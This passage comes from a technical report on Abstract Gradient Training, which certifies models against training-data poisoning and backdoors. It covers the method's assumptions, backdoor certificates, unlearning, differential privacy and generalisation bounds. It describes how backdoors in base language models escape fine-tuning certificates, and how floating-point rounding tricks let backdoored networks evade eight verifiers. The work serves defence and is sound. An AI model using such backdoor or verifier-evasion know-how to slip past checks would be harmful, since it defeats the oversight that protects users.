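The proof assumes that every training run uses the same α, subtracts α times the average gradient at each update, and makes the same number of updates. Many training programs instead choose α or the number of updates based on results. With early stopping, a program measures the model's error on separate validation examples after each epoch and stops when the error no longer falls. Poisoning the training data changes the model, and so changes its validation error and when training stops. Early stopping therefore violates the assumption of a fixed number of updates even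 when the validation data is clean. An attacker who can also poison the validation data has more control over when training ends.

One remedy is to check the box at every possible stopping point, since the induction proves that the box is valid after every update. If training can stop after any epoch from the third to the tenth, a prediction is safe when it holds throughout all eight corresponding boxes, even if the attacker picks the stopping time. The developer must make eight checks instead of one, and the result will often depend on the widest box.

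The same approach covers a choice among a few learning rates. The developer runs AGT once for each candidate and accepts a prediction only if it holds in every final box. If the program instead adjusts the rate during training, AGT can treat α as an interval. With α in [0.01, 0.1] and an average gradient in [−9, −8], the update adds between 0.08 and 0.9 to θ. If an automated search has no fixed limits on the settings, AGT has no fixed range to enclose.

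Developers often tune settings on data that may already contain poison, then fix them for the certified run. The certificate is still true, but only for training with those settings. Clean data might have led the developer to choose different settings, and the certificate doesn't cover the model those would have produced.

For the substitution attacker, the deployed model must also have been trained with the same clipping as the AGT run, because a certificate computed with clipping does not apply to a model trained without it.

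A developer who scales each example's gradient down to a maximum length $C$ can also adapt the rule. No component of a scaled gradient exceeds $C$ in size, so $C$ replaces $\kappa$ for new examples. Scaling moves each component of a clean gradient towards zero without changing its sign, so a component between $g_L$ and $g_U$ ends up between $\min(g_L, 0)$ and $\max(g_U, 0)$. These limits are sound, but they can be much wider than those for clipping by component.

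### One gradient for each example

The aggregation rules split the batch gradient into one term per example and assume that poisoning n examples directly alters only n terms. Sosnin and colleagues make this assumption by defining the loss separately for each example. Batch normalisation, a common technique, violates it because it rescales each unit's activations using their mean and standard deviation over the batch, so every example's output depends on all the others.

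Suppose a unit has activations 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a batch of four. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so batch normalisation turns them into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the attacker changes the fourth example so that its activation falls to 2, the first three normalised values become −1.41, 0 and 1.41. One poisoned example has altered the gradients of three clean ones, but a rule with n = 1 would account for only one altered term.

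Batch normalisation might be handled by first bounding the batch's mean and standard deviation, since at most n activations have changed directly, and then applying interval division as in the bounds for Adam. Each clean example would also become uncertain, and the backward pass would need similar treatment. Layer normalisation is easier because it averages within a single example, so the terms remain separate, though it also needs interval division. Another easier option is to freeze the means and standard deviations from pretraining, as developers often do in fine-tuning, which reduces batch normalisation to multiplication and addition with known numbers.

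Contrastive losses fail for a similar reason. They train a model to give similar representations to matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, and dissimilar representations to non-matching items in the batch. In the usual softmax version, each example's loss contains a sum over the whole batch, so one poisoned item can affect every example's loss.

Some losses are simpler sums over pairs of examples, and AGT could treat each pair as one example with a larger budget. In a batch of 1,000 examples, ten poisoned ones can affect 9,945 of the 499,500 pairs, so the poisoned share roughly doubles, from 1% of examples to 2% of pairs. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, can also double the budget, because each example usually enters two blends.

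The data must also exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions generate its later training data, so early poison can change all of that data. Self-training, in which a model labels new examples and then learns from them, has the same problem but also a partial remedy. If every model in the current box gives an example the same label, that label is safe to use. Otherwise, AGT has to treat the label as uncertain, even if the attacker didn't touch the example.

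### Preprocessing

The function M includes everything that happens to the data before the first update. If a preprocessing step learns from the data, poisoned data can affect the model through it. In their MNIST experiment, Sosnin and colleagues reduced each image from 784 pixels to 32 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data varies most and keeps only the coordinates along them. This step is sound because the attacker in that experiment could change only labels, which PCA does not use.

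The same step would be unsound if the attacker could alter features, even slightly. For example, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.99) and (0, −0.99) vary most in the horizontal direction, so reducing them to one coordinate along that direction turns the first two into 1 and −1 and the others into 0. If the attacker moves the third point to (0, 1.02), the points vary most in the vertical direction instead, so the first two become roughly 0 and the others roughly 1 and −1. Changing one example by 0.03 has changed the inputs of all four by about 1, but AGT would treat three of them as exactly known.

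Deleting an image creates the same difficulty because it changes the directions that PCA finds. A removal certificate therefore requires the developer to compute these directions from other data or keep the old ones when retraining. If the developer keeps the old ones, the deleted image still influences the model a little.

Simpler steps are easier to bound. If a program subtracts the average feature value, an attacker who shifts n of N examples by up to ε can move that average by at most nε/N. With n = 100, N = 60,000 and ε = 0.01, this is less than 0.00002. AGT must then use an interval of that size around every example's features, including the clean ones. Filters that discard unusual or duplicate examples are harder to bound, because one altered example can decide whether the filter keeps several others. It is safest to fix all such steps using trusted data.

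### Pretrained models

Several AGT experiments start from a pretrained model and bound only the fine-tuning. In one, Sosnin and colleagues used GPT-2 to turn each film review into 768 numbers, then trained a small network on them. They assumed that GPT-2's training data was separate from the reviews, so the reviews had no influence on how GPT-2 converts text.

Once a developer has chosen a base model, its weights are known, so a certificate about fine-tuning holds even if an attacker poisoned that model. But the certificate covers only the inputs that the developer checked. A classifier built on a language model with a backdoor, such as those that Souly and colleagues trained, could have certificates for thousands of ordinary texts and still fail on any text that contains the trigger. Even for a checked input, the certificate shows only that poisoned fine-tuning data cannot change the prediction,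 which may already be wrong because of the base model.

To cover an attacker who can poison both stages, the developer would have to run AGT during pretraining and start fine-tuning from the resulting box. Layers that fine-tuning leaves unchanged would then also have interval weights. The runs in the two AGT papers last at most ten epochs, and an initial interval can grow quickly, so computing a useful box for pretraining a large language model seems far from feasible.

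### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proof treats parameters as real numbers, but computers store them with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations and the number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, or in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the result is 1.

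Rounding can make AGT's limits slightly wrong. Interval arithmetic on a computer stays sound if every lower limit is rounded down and every upper limit is rounded up. Sosnin and colleagues implemented AGT in PyTorch, which normally rounds to the nearest representable number, and they do not mention rounding outward. Rounding errors have caused verifiers of trained networks to make mistakes. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that disproved a verifier's robustness claims.

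Careful rounding makes the limits valid for a run in exact arithmetic, but the actual run rounds too. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that limits on a network's exact output need not contain the output a computer produces. They hid small sums like the one above in an MNIST classifier and used the results to trigger a backdoor. One such network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected a backdoor that depended on a precision other than the verifier's own. All eight also missed the hardest backdoor that depended on the order of addition.

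Those networks had weights designed to exploit rounding. A poisoner influences the weights only through gradients, so exploiting rounding would be much harder, and accidental rounding errors are usually small. When a computer adds m numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about m × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 60,000 gradients, that is 0.4% of the sum. If the hardware adds the gradients in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, the limit falls to about 0.0001%. Widening AGT's intervals at every operation by its maximum rounding error would make the box valid for the rounded run. Szász and colleagues likewise conclude that interval propagation is sound in practice if it follows the deployed computation's order, precision and rounding.

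Arbitrary new data creates a more serious gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic. An attacker could insert an example with features so large that the forward pass exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and produces infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"). Clipping usually leaves NaN unchanged, so a single example can turn the average gradient, and then the parameters, into NaN. In exact arithmetic, clipping would have limited that example's effect to κ. The remedy is to assign a zero gradient to any example whose features or gradient are not finite.

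### When the same data gives different models

The proof also requires training to be repeatable, which it often isn't on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU splits a sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary between runs or chip types. A different order can change the rounding error, which then affects later training steps.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers with the same initial weights and the same batches and still got different models. According to the summary of their results in *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022), GPU arithmetic accounted for about 74% of the variation in test accuracy, so changes of seed added comparatively little. If the attacker's budget is zero, AGT's box is a single point, and a model trained with this nondeterminism will almost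 certainly fall outside it. With a larger budget, the box may well be wide enough to contain the model, but the proof does not guarantee that it is.

Training can be made repeatable, but it then takes longer. PyTorch's deterministic mode adds 20–30% to training time, according to *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026). That project instead replaced the one operation that made training nondeterministic in its baseline network, which added about 1%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that the mode guarantees repeatability only within one software release on one platform, so results may still differ on another GPU model.

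To get identical results on different hardware, developers must control the order of additions and the rounding on every device. Recent systems do this. *CertiSum* (2026), for example, describes low-precision training that gives identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and often runs faster than training in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Repeatability therefore slows training less than it used to, at least for developers who can adopt such software.

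### Was the certified run the real one?

A developer who deploys the nominal parameters from an AGT run knows where they came from, but a customer has to trust the developer about this. Checking that the deployed parameters lie in the box is easy, and it establishes that every property proved for the whole box holds for the deployed model. However, the check doesn't provide any information about the training data. A model trained on far more than n poisoned examples can also have parameters in the box, and then the certificate no longer implies that clean data would have led to the same predictions.

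*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes that an independent auditor repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each save the weights at regular intervals and hash every copy, producing a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit changes. Each then combines its hashes into one overall hash. If the overall hashes differ, a binary search finds where the runs first diverged, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 saved copies. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed part.

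Exact hashes are useless if the trainer's and auditor's GPUs round differently. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most differences. Occasionally two nearly equal results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice. On three types of NVIDIA GPU, this method exactly reproduced the training of a 23-million-parameter image classifier and the fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

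Other forms of evidence have larger drawbacks. Attackers have forged "proofs of learning", which compare saved weights but allow small differences. Cryptographic proofs avoid that weakness, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. Trusted hardware is faster, but its guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one GPU.

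*TAO* (2025) checks each operation against its own error tolerance, so results no longer have to match bit for bit. If AGT widened its intervals by the same tolerances, its box would contain every training run that passed all of these checks.

An audit can catch a trainer who secretly adds data or skips steps, but a trainer who follows the agreed procedure will pass even if the agreed dataset was already poisoned. AGT bounds the effect of that poison, provided the trainer is honest. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides tools for checking any step of a language model's pretraining on ordinary hardware. An auditor could check AGT's boxes in the same way, because the two ends of each interval are also numbers that can be computed and hashed.

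The table applies these conditions to common training practices. "At a cost" means the proof allows an extension, though the AGT papers may not implement it.

| Training practice | Covered? | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling in a recorded order | Yes | Deleted examples must leave gaps |
| Full-batch training | Yes | The order does not matter |
| Dropout and random crops | Yes | Every run must repeat the same random choices |
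| Weight decay | Yes | Every run shrinks the parameters by the same factor |
| PCA when only labels are at risk | Yes | The features must be clean |
| Fine-tuning a fixed base model | Yes | Backdoors already in the base model may remain |
| Unknown or data-dependent order | At a cost | Each step needs gradient limits for the whole dataset |
| Uncertain initial parameters | At a cost | The box starts wide and tends to grow |
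| Early stopping | At a cost | The property must hold at every possible stopping point |
| Choosing among a few settings | At a cost | One AGT run for each candidate |
| Scaling each gradient to a maximum length | At a cost | Clean gradient intervals stretch towards zero |
| Losses summed over pairs | At a cost | The budget must count affected pairs |
| GPU training that is not repeatable | At a cost | Intervals need extra width for rounding |
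| Batch normalisation with live batch averages | No | One poisoned example alters every gradient |
| Softmax contrastive losses | No | One poisoned example enters every term |
| PCA on features the attacker can alter | No | Small changes can alter every input |
| Pretraining on poisoned data | No | AGT would have to bound the pretraining too |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Early poison can change all later data |

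## What the parameter bounds say about accuracy, backdoors and other outcomes

A defender can turn AGT's final region Θ into a statement about accuracy or backdoors by writing the attacker's aim as a quantity J(θ) and computing an upper limit on it over Θ. By the theorem proved earlier, that limit holds for every dataset in T(D).

### The attacker's aims as formulas

Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) be the examples on which the defender judges the model. An untargeted attack tries to raise the mean loss on them:

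$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i, \theta),\, y_i\big).$$

Sosnin and colleagues point out in the first AGT paper that if the attacker aims to stop training from converging, the evaluation examples are usually the training examples. If the concern is accuracy in use, they are held-out test examples.

A targeted attack tries to push predictions outside a safe set S(x, y), which lists the outputs the defender can tolerate for an input x with correct label y. The quantity to bound is the share of predictions that fall outside it:

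$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i, \theta) \notin S(x_i, y_i)\big],$$

where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The safe set can be larger than the correct answer alone. In the example Sosnin and colleagues give, a car that mistakes a lane marking for a person makes a safe error, but the reverse error is dangerous. For a predicted steering angle, the safe set could be every angle within two degrees of the right one. If it contains only the correct label, J is the error rate, and subtracting its upper limit from 1 gives the certified accuracy.

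A backdoor attacker also alters the input after training. Let V(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker's triggers can produce. The attack succeeds on an input if at least one of these versions leads to an unsafe output:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } x^* \in V(x_i) \text{ has } f(x^*, \theta) \notin S(x_i, y_i)\big].$$

The upper limit holds for all attackers, including stealthy ones who keep the model behaving normally on inputs without the trigger, even though the formula doesn't require such behavior.

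### From datasets to parameters, and then to single examples

Each of the three quantities is an average of terms gᵢ(θ), one for each example. Sosnin and colleagues bound it in two steps:

$$\max_{\tilde D \in T(D)} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} g_i\big(M(\tilde D)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} g_i(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} g_i(\theta).$$

The first inequality is the earlier theorem. The second allows the worst model to differ from example to example. This makes the limit looser but much easier to compute, because the defender can treat every example separately.

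The four-example dataset used earlier shows how much each approximation loosens the error bound. An attacker who could shift one label by up to 0.5 could make two steps of training end anywhere between θ = 1.2 and θ = 1.35, and AGT gave the interval [1.15, 1.4]. On the four original examples, the nominal model, θ = 1.275, has a mean squared error of 0.73. The error rises to 0.90 for the worst reachable model, θ = 1.2, and to 1.03 for the worst model in AGT's interval, θ = 1.15. Bounding each example's error separately gives a mean of 1.07, because the error on the example (1, 1) is largest at θ = 1.4 and the errors on the other three are largest at θ = 1.15.

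The second step can loosen the bound far more when J counts mistakes. Suppose the model answers "yes" to an input x if θx is above 1, and the test set has two inputs, x = 0.8 with correct answer "yes" and x = 0.75 with correct answer "no". A model gets the first wrong if θ is at most 1.25 and the second wrong if θ is above 1.33. The attacker can cause either mistake but never both, so every reachable model has an accuracy of at least 50%. Bounding each input separately counts both as wrong, so the certified accuracy is 0%.

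Collective certificates avoid this by looking for the one model that is worst for the whole test set. In the later AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues say collective certificates are tighter but take more computation. Their own method certifies one prediction at a time.

### Testing a single prediction

To certify one prediction, the defender runs the input through the network with an interval for every weight, as in the forward pass of training. The result is a lower limit Lⱼ and an upper limit Uⱼ on each class's score. Since the model predicts the class with the highest score, it predicts class t throughout Θ if

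$$L_t > U_j \qquad \text{for every other class } j.$$

When this test fails, the limits may still rule out some classes. No model in Θ can predict class i if another class has a lower limit above Uᵢ. Suppose a driving system's scores for an object lie in these intervals:

$$\text{pedestrian } [1.0,\, 2.0], \qquad \text{cyclist } [0.5,\, 1.4], \qquad \text{lane marking } [-1.0,\, 0.3].$$

The first test fails for "pedestrian", because "cyclist" could score 1.4 when "pedestrian" scores only 1.0. But "lane marking" can score at most 0.3, which is below 1.0, so no model in the region predicts it. If the car brakes for both pedestrians and cyclists, the safe set contains both classes, and poisoning cannot cause an unsafe answer here. In the first AGT paper, the printed formula for the remaining classes mistakenly compares each class's upper limit with its own lower limit. The sentence before the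 formula correctly describes a comparison between different classes.

The same intervals also bound the loss. Cross-entropy decreases as the labelled class's score rises and increases with every other score, so it is largest when the label has its lowest score and the other classes have their highest. If the label is "pedestrian", those scores are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.3, and the loss is at most 1.09. Squared error is largest at the end of the output interval further from the label.

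Comparing separate intervals can miss relations between scores. If one class scores h + 1 and another scores h, with h anywhere in [0, 3], their intervals are [1, 4] and [0, 3]. These overlap, so the test fails, even though the first class's score is always 1 higher. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would certify the prediction. In their later paper, Sosnin and colleagues allow for this by letting J be any weighted sum of the scores, such as one class's score minus another's.

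### Certified correct and certified stable

Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction for an input x *certified correct* if every model in Θ gives x its correct label. They call it *certified stable* if every model in Θ gives x the same label as the nominal model. A prediction is therefore certified correct exactly when it is certified stable and the nominal model labels x correctly.

Suppose the nominal model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. The test certifies 900 of its predictions as stable, of which 870 are correct and 30 are wrong, and leaves the other 100 undecided. The certified accuracy is 87%. Every model in the region also makes the 30 stable mistakes, so no dataset in T(D) leads to an accuracy above 97%.

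Certified accuracy depends on both how accurate the model is and how much poison could change its predictions, while stability depends only on the effect of the poison. A model that ignores its training data and always answers "normal" has completely stable predictions, but its certified accuracy is only the share of cases that are normal. Checking stability also doesn't require the correct label, so a deployed system can do it for queries whose answers aren't known yet.

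Certified accuracy applies only to the test set used. If 87% of 1,000 test images are certified, the share among all the images the system will be used on could be a little lower or higher, as with any accuracy measured on a sample. The test labels also have to be correct. An attacker who can alter them can make the certified accuracy meaningless without touching the training data.

### What a backdoor certificate covers

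Certifying an input x against a backdoor uses the same test, except that an interval, or another shape that encloses V(x), replaces the single input. The limits on the scores must then hold for every combination of weights in Θ and input in V(x).

In the running example, suppose the input is x = 1 and the answer is "yes" if θx is above 1. Without a trigger, AGT's interval puts θx between 1.15 and 1.4, which certifies the answer "yes". If the attacker can also shift x by up to 0.15, the lowest value of θx in the box is 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.9775, so the certificate fails. Yet no attack succeeds, because the lowest value any reachable model gives is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. The certificate fails only because the interval includes models with θ below 1.18, which no dataset in T(D) produces.

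Other trigger sizes lead to different outcomes. The table gives the lowest value of θx for the nominal model, the worst reachable model and the worst model in AGT's interval.

| Largest shift of x | Nominal | Reachable | In the interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.275 | 1.20 | 1.15 | Certified |
| 0.10 | 1.148 | 1.08 | 1.035 | Certified |
| 0.15 | 1.084 | 1.02 | 0.978 | Safe but not certified |
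| 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.92 | The attack needs poisoned data |
| 0.25 | 0.956 | 0.90 | 0.863 | The attack works on the clean model |

In the last row, the trigger changes the answer of a model trained on clean data. The backdoor formula still counts this as a success for the attacker, although poisoning played no part. Such cases can dominate the results. In the retinal-scan experiment of Sosnin and colleagues, shifting test pixels by up to 0.009 brought the certified backdoor accuracy below 50% without any poisoning.

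To measure what poisoning adds, a defender can run an ordinary test-time attack on the nominal model and exclude every input on which it succeeds, since those errors need no poisoned data. The number of uncertified inputs that remain is an upper bound on the number for which errors require poisoned data. In the table, this would remove the last row and keep the two above it.

The formula is pessimistic in another way because it allows a different trigger for every input. Real backdoors usually use a single trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase, for all inputs, and this generally does less harm than choosing the best trigger for each one.

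The guarantee covers only triggered inputs in V(x). Sosnin and colleagues define V(x) as the set of inputs whose features each differ from the original by at most ε. This set includes images with faint noise added everywhere, but not images with a bright sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. To cover a 3 × 3 sticker at a known place on an MNIST image, the defender can let those nine pixels range from 0 to 1 and keep the others fixed. If the sticker can be anywhere, the defender needs a separate check for each of the 26 × 26 = 676 positions. Triggers made of words are harder to cover, because an attacker can use almost any phrase, and a small box around a text's numerical representation contains few of the versions of that text with a phrase added.

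T(D) must also include the poisoned training examples. An attacker who plants a sticker backdoor normally adds the sticker to some training images and changes their labels. A threat model that limits pixel changes to 0.01 excludes those images, however large V(x) is. The defender has to raise the limit to 1 or use the substitution attacker, with clipping.

### Predictions that survive a deletion

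A stable prediction can be useful even without an attacker. Under data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, people can ask a company to delete their records, but a model trained on those records may still reflect them. Retraining from scratch for every request is expensive. SISA, a method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, trains several models on separate parts of the data so that a deletion requires retraining only part of the system, but each model then learns from less data. Other methods adjust the parameters and prove that the result is statistically close to that of retraining, though close parameters don't by themselves guarantee that the predictions agree.

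Sosnin and colleagues suggest running AGT once with the removal attacker and a budget of n. If AGT certifies a prediction as stable, removing any n or fewer records and retraining would not change it. The company could then keep answering those queries with the old model and retrain only when the number of deletion requests exceeds n.

In the four-example dataset, AGT's interval for θ after one deletion was [0.77, 1.77]. For x = 1.4, θx is at least 1.08, so no single deletion can change the answer "yes". AGT can't certify the answer for x = 1, and deleting the example (2, 4) does change it to "no" by lowering θ to 0.96. AGT also can't certify the answer for x = 1.2, although the lowest θx after any actual deletion is 1.15, so no single deletion changes that answer.

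A system may still reveal information about deleted records even if all its answers have such certificates, so the claim by Sosnin and colleagues that it could potentially stay online "with no risk to user data privacy" is too strong in general. The certificate covers the predicted label, but many services also return a probability, which can change after a deletion even when the label doesn't. The deleted records also still affect the stored parameters, so anyone who obtains those may learn something about the records. If the company refuses queries that it can't certify, its refusals depend on the deleted data too, because AGT used that data to compute the region.

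### Less noise for private predictions

Differential privacy gives a stricter guarantee. It requires random noise, and it limits how much any one record can affect the probability of any outcome. A random procedure A satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of outcomes O,

$$\Pr\big(A(D) \in O\big) \;\le\; e^{\lambda}\, \Pr\big(A(D') \in O\big) + \delta.$$

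A smaller λ means stronger privacy. The usual symbol for λ is ε, but here ε already stands for the size of a change to the features. The guarantee is called pure if δ = 0 and approximate otherwise.

In private prediction, a company trains a model in the ordinary way and adds noise to each answer. The amount of noise depends on the answer's sensitivity, which is how much one record can change the answer. For an answer of 0 or 1, the global sensitivity, taken over all possible datasets, is 1. Laplace noise with scale 1/λ then gives pure privacy, but for λ = 1 it would often turn a 0 into a 1. Most answers have a much lower sensitivity on the actual dataset, called the local sensitivity, but the company cannot simply use it to set the noise, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about the data.

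Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith solved this problem in 2007 with smooth sensitivity. It takes the local sensitivity of every other dataset into account, but discounts it by a factor of e^(−β) for each record that differs from the actual one:

$$SS = \max_{k \ge 0}\; e^{-\beta k} A_k.$$

Here Aₖ is the largest local sensitivity among datasets that differ from D in at most k records.

AGT can bound this quantity. Suppose it certifies that a prediction stays the same after any n substitutions, and take a dataset fewer than n changes away from D. One more change still leaves it within n changes of D, so the prediction is the same and the local sensitivity is 0. The nearest dataset with a local sensitivity of 1 is therefore at least n changes away, which gives

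$$SS \le e^{-\beta n}.$$

*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that would allow the slightly smaller value e^(−β(n+1)). The argument above doesn't support that value, because if the prediction can change after n + 1 substitutions, some dataset n substitutions away may have a local sensitivity of 1.

Laplace noise with scale 2·SS/λ gives approximate privacy if β is at most λ/(2 ln(2/δ)), which is 0.041 for λ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If AGT certifies a prediction for n = 100 substitutions, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−4.1) = 0.017 and the noise has scale 0.033, which is 30 times smaller than the scale of 1 that global sensitivity requires. If the company rounds the noisy answer to 0 or 1, it would give the wrong answer 30% of the time with global sensitivity and about once in 6.7 million times with AGT's bound. But the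 certificate reduces the noise only if it holds for at least 17 substitutions.

Ghitu and Wicker extend the method to regression, where the answer is a number and may have no limits. They run AGT for several values of k and compute an interval for the answer in each case, with lower limit Lₖ and upper limit Uₖ. A dataset k changes away and its neighbour, at most k + 1 changes away, then differ by at most

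$$\max\big(U_{k+1} - L_k,\;\; U_k - L_{k+1}\big).$$

A bound for a larger k also holds for every smaller k, so a few runs are enough if one of them lets the attacker replace the whole dataset. Clipping keeps the interval from that run finite. The resulting noise level is finite even when global sensitivity is infinite, and Ghitu and Wicker believe theirs is the first method to achieve this with pure differential privacy.

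The printed algorithm needs correcting before use, because it measures how far the answer can move from the nominal one rather than how far it can move between neighbouring datasets. Suppose the nominal answer is 1.275, and the intervals are [1.15, 1.4] for one change (k = 1) and [1.0, 1.6] for two (k = 2). A dataset one change away could give 1.15 and its neighbour 1.6, a difference of 0.45, but the printed algorithm would use 0.125 for k = 1 and add too little noise. The captions for the experiments refer to the version that compares two values of k.

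They tested the method on California house prices, with a small network and 16,512 training records. At λ = 1, its average error under pure privacy was 4.5 times lower than with noise based on global sensitivity. Under approximate privacy, its mean squared error was over 30 times lower. They also tested PATE, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and averages their answers, so that one record affects only one model. Every variant of PATE they tried was more accurate than AGT on the full data, so AGT's large gains are over a weak baseline. Plain PATE was the most accurate method under pure privacy. Under approximate privacy, the most accurate was PATE with AGT's bounds applied to each of its models. Its squared error was within 0.06 of the non-private 0.94 when λ was 2 or more.

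Pure differential privacy benefits less because it needs noise from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. Ghitu and Wicker calculate that smooth sensitivity must be below about 12% of global sensitivity for Cauchy noise to give a smaller error than Laplace noise at any confidence level.

### Releasing the model itself

In private prediction, every answered query weakens the privacy guarantee. Private learning instead adds noise during training, so the company can publish the parameters and anyone can query the model without limit. The standard method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step.

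Ghitu and Wicker observe that a model's parameters are also a numerical output, so AGT can bound their sensitivity too. Their algorithm, Abstract Gradient Sampling, trains for a number of steps without noise while AGT computes boxes for several values of k. It then adds noise to the parameters in proportion to their smooth sensitivity. If training continues, the boxes shrink to the single noisy point, because the noise has already protected the data used up to then. Each release of noisy parameters adds to the total privacy loss.

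The method works best for very small models. The sensitivity adds up the movements of all the parameters, so each parameter receives more noise as their number grows. The permitted β is also inversely proportional to the number of parameters. In one test with 18 parameters and λ = 1, β was 1/36, so a dataset had to differ from the original by 25 more records for its weight to halve. Ghitu and Wicker put the computation at about ten times AGT's usual overhead, since each value of k needs its own pass.

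That test used 20,000 film reviews from IMDB. A fixed language model turned each review into numbers, and only a small classifier needed private training. A second test used 28,596 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 4 and a classifier with 45 parameters. Under pure privacy, Abstract Gradient Sampling matched the non-private accuracy at λ = 5 on the reviews and λ = 15 on the digits. The guarantee at λ = 15 is very weak, because one record may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁵, which is more than three million. At λ = 1, DP-SGD with tuned settings and modern accounting of its privacy loss was already about as accurate as the non-private model.

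The new method did better against DP-SGD when DP-SGD used the same training settings and its privacy loss was simply added up across steps. Under approximate privacy on the reviews, the new method also beat PATE by more than ten percentage points for λ between 1.5 and 7. These comparisons are fair tests of how much noise each analysis requires, but they aren't a reason for a company to replace a well-tuned DP-SGD, except perhaps when data is scarce. On another set of film-review sentences, combining the new method with DP-SGD beat DP-SGD alone when there were 10,000 training sentences, but DP-SGD alone did better in most other settings.

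### Predicting performance on new data

In October 2026 Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used the same boxes to bound the generalisation gap, a model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on its training data. They relied on an old stability result that the expected gap is small if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss only slightly. This holds because new and training examples come from the same source and differ only in whether the model has learned from them.

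AGT can bound the effect of a replacement, but only for the dataset at hand. The expected gap is an average over all the training sets the same source might have produced. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bridge the two with the idea behind smooth sensitivity. Let Uₖ be a limit on the effect of one replacement for every dataset within k changes of the observed one. AGT supplies it by bounding the loss over the box for k + 1 substitutions. For N training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

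$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; \Big(\max_{0 \le k \le N} U_k\, e^{-\beta k}\Big) \exp\!\Big(\beta \sqrt{\tfrac{N}{2} \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tfrac{N \beta^2}{8}\Big).$$

We need the second factor because we know only one dataset. When β = 1/√N, it doesn't depend on N and is about 3.9 for 95% confidence. If Uₖ is at most proportional to (k + 1)/N, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√N as the dataset grows.

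Earlier guarantees of this kind relied on properties of the loss, such as a known limit on its slope, that are rarely available for neural networks. This guarantee requires only that the box for N substitutions give a finite range of losses, which AGT checks directly. For models trained on 500 examples for 100 steps, computing bounds for 100 values of k took two to four seconds.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the bound on half-moons, MNIST, ImageNet photographs and classifiers that detect hate speech from a language model's output. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones that are also sound. Some common estimates are as tight or tighter, but they are not guaranteed to hold, and one repeatedly fell below the true gap on half-moons. A version of the bound that uses the worst possible test input instead of an average was much less informative, because on half-moons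 the worst input usually lay far from any data.

The theorem concerns the expected gap over many possible training sets, but a developer usually cares about the one model they have. An appendix gives a much looser bound for that model. With 500 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 56 times the width of the loss interval for 500 substitutions, plus a further term.

Most of the experiments also use a separate validation set of 500 or 1,000 examples to estimate Uₖ. With 1,000, a developer can bound the finished model's error rate directly. By a standard inequality, the true rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. The stability bound is more useful for studying a training procedure than for checking one model. Even then, if one procedure has a smaller bound than another, that doesn't prove it generalises better. Elmecker-Plakolm and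 Wicker warn that AGT's intervals may just be tighter for that procedure.

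## Why the bounds widen during training and how to tighten them

AGT's box is always valid, but it can become too wide to certify anything. Some of the width is real, because different datasets lead to different parameters. The rest comes from the interval calculation, and over a long training run it can be many times larger than the real part.

### Why a box never shrinks

AGT subtracts α times the interval for the average gradient from each parameter's interval. The new width is therefore

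$$(\theta_U - \alpha \bar g_L) - (\theta_L - \alpha \bar g_U) \;=\; (\theta_U - \theta_L) + \alpha\,(\bar g_U - \bar g_L).$$

The last bracket is never negative, so the width cannot shrink. Lorenz and colleagues derived the same rule for FullCert, which also trains with intervals.

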